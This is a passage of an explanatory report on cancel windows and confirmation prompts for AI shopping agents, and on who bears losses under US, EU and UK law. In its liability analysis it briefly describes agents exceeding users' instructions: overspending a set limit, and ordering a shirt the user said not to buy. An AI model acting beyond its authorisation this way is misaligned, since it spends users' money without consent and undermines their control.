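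- **2:00.** The payment service sends a notice to Maya's app, showing her original request, the boots, the size, the price and the delivery address. She is on a plane.
- **2:30.** She hasn't opened it. The service sends a reminder and tells her partner, who can cancel but not approve.
- **3:00.** She still hasn't opened it, so the service doesn't place the order. The notice now asks for her approval.
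- **6:10.** She lands, opens the notice and approves. The service checks that the price is still $180, and the agent orders the boots.
- **3:00 the next day.** If she hadn't answered by now, the request would have expired and the agent wouldn't have bought anything.

If Maya had opened the notice at 2:10 and done nothing, the agent would have ordered the boots at 3:00, as with an ordinary cancel window. If she had opened it at 2:55, the service could have moved the deadline to 3:10 to give her at least 15 minutes. The service should count the notice as opened only if Maya opens it, not if her partner or the agent does. It should also save the exact order, as *Agent-First Tool API* recommends, so that the agent can't change it between her approval and the purchase.

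The hybrid doesn't help if Maya opens the notice and misses the mistake. It also doesn't protect a user if a scammer has coached them to open the notice and wait, or if a thief has stolen their recovery key.

The cost model gives a rough estimate of when the hybrid is worthwhile. If people catch 60% of mistakes whenever they look, and four in five of those who miss the window answer the later request, the hybrid becomes cheaper than an ordinary window once the possible loss exceeds about $250. For a $200 purchase, the hybrid costs $3.59 and the ordinary window $3.40. For a $5,000 purchase, they cost $39.68 and $59.08.

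If everyone who opens a confirmation prompt answers it, a prompt that stays open for the same 25 hours would cost even less on these assumptions, at $2.89 for the $200 purchase, because Maya could approve it as soon as she saw it. If one in ten people read the request and never press a button, the prompt costs $4.12 and the hybrid $3.89. The hybrid's advantage therefore comes from people who look at an order, are happy with it and do nothing.

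## Does silence count as consent, and who pays if the window lapses?

Silence alone rarely creates a contract, but an order can bind the user after a cancel window if the user had already authorised the agent to buy. Who pays is much less clear when the agent makes a mistake and the user gets a notice but doesn't cancel. No court appears to have decided such a case.

### The instruction and the silence

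When someone uses a cancel window, their instruction to the agent to buy something and their later silence after a notice about a particular order might both count as consent, but the instruction carries far more legal weight.

In the English case Felthouse v Bindley (1862), a man offered to buy his nephew's horse and wrote that he would consider the horse his if he heard nothing more. The nephew didn't reply, and the court found no contract, even though the nephew had meant to sell. American law makes some exceptions, for example where past dealings make it reasonable to expect a person to say so if they don't want the goods.

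An instruction gives the agent authority to act. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine distinguishes express authority, such as an order for two concert tickets at up to $400 each, from implied authority, such as some discretion over the regular grocery order. It notes that courts haven't yet applied these principles to autonomous AI systems. But the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, already allows software to form a contract even if no person reviewed what it did.

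Suppose Maya tells her agent to buy waterproof hiking boots in her size for up to $200. If it finds a pair for $180, her instruction covers the order, so her silence doesn't matter. If it picks a pair for $240, her instruction doesn't cover the order, and the company that runs the agent would have to argue that she agreed by not cancelling. *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Luitel, 2026) gives a starker example, in which a user tells an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it, and the agent orders one anyway. A cancellation notice would be a weak basis for charging that user.

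A provider is therefore safer using the window as a last check on orders the user has already authorised than as a way to get authorisation. The provider also needs proof of the user's instruction. AP2's signed mandates can supply this, but Luitel points out that they don't determine who bears the loss. The AI AGENT Act, a US Senate bill from July 2026, would generally require agents that act for users to record their actions in real time.

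People can also agree in advance that their silence will count as consent. Book clubs long worked this way, sending members the month's selection unless they refused it. A 1973 rule from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, required clubs to announce each selection and give members at least ten days to refuse, a cancel window much longer than 30 minutes.

The Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act, a 2010 US law, requires clear terms and express informed consent before a company charges customers for online purchases under an arrangement that treats their silence as acceptance. The law fits Amazon's Auto Buy fairly well, since Amazon runs the assistant and sells many of the goods. It is harder to apply to an independent agent, because the shop receives an ordinary order and doesn't know that the customer's silence was treated as consent.

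### FTC v. Amazon

The closest US case concerns children who bought things inside apps on their parents' accounts. Amazon introduced in-app purchases in November 2011. Many of the apps were free to download, but the items inside them cost from $0.99 to $99.99, according to Hunton's *Judge Rules That Amazon Unfairly Billed Parents for Their Kids' In-App Purchases*. A child could spend real money on a "boatload of doughnuts" in a game without a parent's approval.

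Amazon added checks gradually. Courthouse News' *Amazon Must Pay for Billing Children* reports that the company began to require a password for charges of $20 or more in 2012. In 2013 it extended this to all in-app charges, but inconsistently, according to the FTC. Amazon didn't require informed consent until June 2014, and the FTC sued the following month.

In April 2016, Judge John Coughenour ruled that Amazon had billed customers unfairly. Under US law, a practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. The FTC doesn't have to show that the company deceived anyone.

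The judge rejected Amazon's argument that customers weren't injured because it gave refunds freely. As the FTC explains in its summary of the ruling, many customers probably never knew they had bought anything, so counting complaints would understate the harm. The time others spent seeking refunds was a further injury. In addition, Amazon's stated policy was that in-app purchases were final (Carrier Management, 2016).

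The FTC's summary doesn't discuss emailed notices, but the reasoning about refunds applies to them too. An email that arrives after the charge helps only the customers who read it, and they still have to ask for their money back. A notice sent before the charge spares customers the refund request, but only if they see it in time.

Amazon also said that customers preferred a smooth experience without passwords. The judge replied that a company can offer this and still ask for consent, for example by giving clear notice and asking for authorisation at the start. This suggests that one well-explained request could cover an agent's later purchases.

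The ruling against Amazon applied to all in-app charges that account users made "without express, informed authorization", according to ABA Journal's *Judge says Amazon must refund parents for in-app purchases made by children*. The judge refused the FTC's request for an injunction, and the case ended with Amazon agreeing to refund up to $70 million, as Davis+Gilbert reports.

Maya's position differs from the parents' because she asked for boots, while they hadn't asked for the doughnuts. A provider that explains the cancel window when she sets up the agent, and stays within her instructions, has a much better case than Amazon had. Its case looks more like Amazon's if it switches on automatic buying in an update and mentions it in small print. The judge criticised Amazon for a disclosure link that was in smaller text than the rest of the screen and had nothing to show that customers could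 click on it.

### What EU law requires before and after the order

EU consumer law requires a clear act by the buyer. Under the Consumer Rights Directive, an online order button must be labelled "order with obligation to pay" or something equally clear. If it isn't, the order doesn't bind the consumer.

The EU's top court applied this strictly in the Conny case in 2024. A tenant had hired a debt recovery agency online to reclaim excess rent, for a third of the yearly saving if it succeeded. Lewis Silkin's *CJEU considers what an online order button should tell consumers* explains that the landlords challenged the agency's authority to act for the tenant because its order button lacked the required words. The court held that the button must show the obligation to pay even if payment depends on a condition, according to Inside Privacy's *CJEU clarifies online order buttons*. An agent provider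 that charges for its service should therefore label its sign-up button correctly, or someone may later dispute the agent's authority.

The shop may have a valid order button, but in an agent purchase the agent presses it. CERRE's *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection*, a July 2026 paper by the law professor Christoph Busch, says it is unresolved whether an agent can acknowledge the obligation to pay on a consumer's behalf. If the agent orders through a direct software connection, there may be no button. A confirmation prompt would at least provide an explicit act by the user, but an expired cancel window wouldn't.

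The same directive bans inertia selling, in which a trader sends goods nobody ordered and demands payment unless the recipient returns them. The recipient owes nothing, and silence doesn't count as consent. The ban would probably apply to a shop whose assistant says "We think you'll love these boots and will ship them tomorrow unless you cancel" to someone who never asked for boots. It is less likely to apply when an agent exceeds a user's real instruction, because the shop has received an order in the user's name.

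An EU consumer usually has 14 days after the goods arrive to withdraw from an online purchase without giving a reason. If Maya lived in the EU and her agent bought boots in the wrong size, she could return them for a refund of the price and standard delivery, though she might have to pay the return postage. Since June 2026, traders have also had to offer an online withdrawal function, so cancelling should take only a few clicks.

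The exceptions include many purchases for which a cancel window would be most useful. There is no general right to withdraw from:

- made-to-measure goods and food that spoils quickly
- hotel rooms and leisure bookings for a particular date
- flights and train tickets
- digital content, once the download has begun with the buyer's express consent and acknowledgement that they lose the right
- anything from a private seller

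The exception for digital content raises the same problem as the order button. If Maya's agent downloads a $90 market report and ticks the box that gives up her right to withdraw, it isn't clear that she has expressly consented to anything.

### Can silence authorise a payment in Europe?

EU payment law also requires banks to verify the customer with two factors, such as a phone and a fingerprint, for most online payments that the customer starts. The approval must be specific to the amount and the recipient. Letting a cancel window lapse doesn't verify the customer, so these payments need some other arrangement.

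The user can authenticate once and agree that the merchant may collect later payments without the user's involvement. The bank can also skip authentication for some low-risk payments, including many under €30 and payments to recipients on the user's trusted list. Neither option gives an agent much freedom to buy from a new shop at a price the user hasn't seen.

EU law also gives a refund right to customers who authorise a merchant's charge in advance without knowing the exact amount. If the charge is higher than they could reasonably have expected, they have eight weeks to ask the bank for a refund. The bank's contract can remove this right if the customer gave consent directly to the bank and, where applicable, had notice of the payment at least four weeks ahead. So a customer who was given notice can sometimes bear the loss under EU law, but four weeks is over 1,300 times as long as a 30-minute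 cancel window.

The EU is replacing these rules with a new Payment Services Regulation, which negotiators provisionally agreed in November 2025. In *Impact of PSD3* (2026), Clifford Chance expects it to apply in the first half of 2028. The final text clarifies when payments that merchants initiate need authentication, according to Arthur Cox's *PSD3 and PSR final compromise texts published*. William Fry's *PSR PSD3 EU payment services legislation is agreed* reports that banks and other payment providers will also have to offer spending limits and ways to block payments. These duties are not specific to AI agents.

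### The EU's proposed rules for shopping agents

The proposed Digital Fairness Act, which the European Commission published on 11 November 2026, deals with agents directly. Dolejš, in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*, describes draft rules for companies that offer consumers software able to make contracts for them. When a consumer first uses such a system, they would have to choose one of three settings:

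- The consumer confirms every contract.
- The consumer confirms only some contracts, using criteria such as a maximum price.
- The agent makes contracts without confirmation.

The company would have to send the consumer a lasting record of their choice, and the consumer could change that choice at any time. An agent that asks for approval would first have to give the consumer basic information, including the price and the trader's identity.

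A cancel window isn't one of the three settings, but it would fit most easily with the third, as an extra safeguard for someone who has chosen not to confirm purchases. It probably wouldn't satisfy the first, because a user who asked to confirm every purchase hasn't confirmed one by missing a notice. Under the second, a provider could use windows for boots under €200 and prompts for anything more expensive, if the user set that limit. The main effect of the settings on cancel windows would be to stop providers from treating silence as consent unless the user had actively chosen that.

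These rules may change. Parliament and the member states' governments have yet to take positions, and the act would apply 12 months after it enters into force, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) leaves open whether the proposal would adequately protect people who use AI agents. Maya's choice of settings would show what she agreed to, but it wouldn't by itself settle who pays if the agent ignores that choice.

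### Who bears the loss in the US?

US rules limit what customers lose to unauthorised payments, typically to $50 on a credit card and up to $500 on a debit card if they report the problem in time. Card networks often reduce this to zero. The bank usually pays at first, but Davis Wright Tremaine explains that it can pass the loss to the merchant's side unless the merchant can prove the customer authorised the payment.

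The limits cover only "unauthorised" payments, which for debit cards and bank transfers generally exclude payments by someone to whom the customer gave the card or login details. The CFPB's official commentary says that if a customer gives a family member access and that person spends more than agreed, the customer is fully liable until they tell the bank that the person no longer has permission. If courts treated an AI agent like the family member, Maya would have to pay for the $240 boots even though her spending limit was $200.

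| What happened to Maya's debit card | Who probably bears the loss | How settled is this? |
|---|---|---|
| A thief stole the card details and used them | The bank or the merchant, above a small cap | Settled |
| The agent bought what she asked for, but she changed her mind | Maya, unless she can return it | Mostly settled |
| The agent exceeded her instructions | Maya, if the family-member rule applies | Untested for AI agents |
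| She cancelled in the agent's app, but the payment went through | Unclear, because she told the provider and not the bank | Untested |

The definition of an unauthorised payment doesn't mention cancellation notices. If a payment was unauthorised when the agent made it, there is no obvious reason why an unread message from the provider would change that. Under the CFPB's commentary, a bank also can't increase a customer's liability for negligence, even if the customer wrote their PIN on the card.

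But a customer's silence can eventually make them liable. If unauthorised transfers appear on a statement and the customer doesn't report them within 60 days, the customer can be liable, but only for transfers after those 60 days that a report would have prevented.

### Would a UK bank reimburse a scam?

The UK has gone further than the US in protecting people who are tricked into sending money to fraudsters. Since October 2024, banks have had to reimburse most victims of these authorised push payment scams for domestic transfers, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving banks split the cost equally, and the victim may have to cover up to £100 of the loss.

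A bank can refuse a claim if the customer was grossly negligent, which is a much higher bar than ordinary carelessness. Ignoring a specific warning from the bank that the payment is probably a scam can meet that bar, but ignoring a standard warning that everyone sees doesn't. The bank can't refuse a claim for gross negligence if the customer was vulnerable in a way that affected their ability to protect themselves from the scam.

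Suppose Maya lived in Britain and her agent found a used bicycle for £500, gave her 30 minutes to cancel, then paid by bank transfer to a seller who turned out to be a fraudster. The notice only said "Bicycle, £500, pays at 2:30", so missing it would hardly amount to gross negligence. The bank would have a stronger argument that she was grossly negligent if the bank itself had told her that the seller's account was linked to fraud and she had let the payment go ahead.

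The scheme may not apply, however, because it protects customers whom a fraudster deceives into making a payment, and here the fraudster deceived the agent. A sensible reading would treat the agent's mistake as Maya's, since she would otherwise lose protection by delegating the purchase. The regulator doesn't appear to have addressed this. The scheme also doesn't cover card payments or honest mistakes, so it wouldn't help if a genuine seller delivered a bicycle that was too small.

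### Should an ignored notice cost the user anything?

Existing law leaves room for two positions. On one view, a user who gets a clear notice and doesn't cancel should bear at least part of the loss. Only the user knows that the boots are the wrong size or that a relative has already bought the headphones. The shop has done nothing wrong, and if it has to absorb these losses, it may block agents altogether. A user who never pays for a mistake also has little reason to read the notices. In the cost model's $200 example, a fall in the catch rate from 60% to 30% would add 84 cents to the average loss per flagged purchase.

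On the other view, the provider should pay because it decided that silence counts as permission, how long the window lasts, and where the notice goes. It can improve all of these, while the user can't do much about a message that arrives during a flight. In the same example, raising the reach rate from 70% to 90% would cut the average loss by 48 cents per flagged purchase. If the user bears the loss, the provider saves none of that money and has less reason to raise the rate.

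*The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) makes a similar argument about addictive app features. It objects that EU proposals leave people to protect themselves from designs that companies have chosen and tested, and says that an off switch shouldn't excuse a manipulative design. A cancel button isn't manipulative in itself, but a provider could use it to blame customers for missing a window that few of them see in time.

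The provider's responsibility seems strongest when the user hasn't opened the notice. Someone who didn't see the notice hasn't decided about the purchase, and the provider could have asked for approval instead. The provider can also spread the cost of mistakes across flagged purchases. In the $200 example, mistakes that get past the window cost $2.32 per flagged purchase, so a provider could cover all of them for roughly that much, plus the cost of handling claims. It would have to require users to return the goods where possible, or some would keep them and claim the money.

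The case for sharing the loss is stronger if Maya opened the notice and it clearly showed the mistake. Suppose it showed "You asked for size 8" next to "Ordering size 9", and she read it at 2:05 and did nothing. It would be reasonable for her to pay the $10 return postage and for the provider to cover anything the shop won't refund. The provider should have to prove that she opened the notice and show its exact wording. If it listed only "Hiking boots, $180", she shouldn't have to pay anything.
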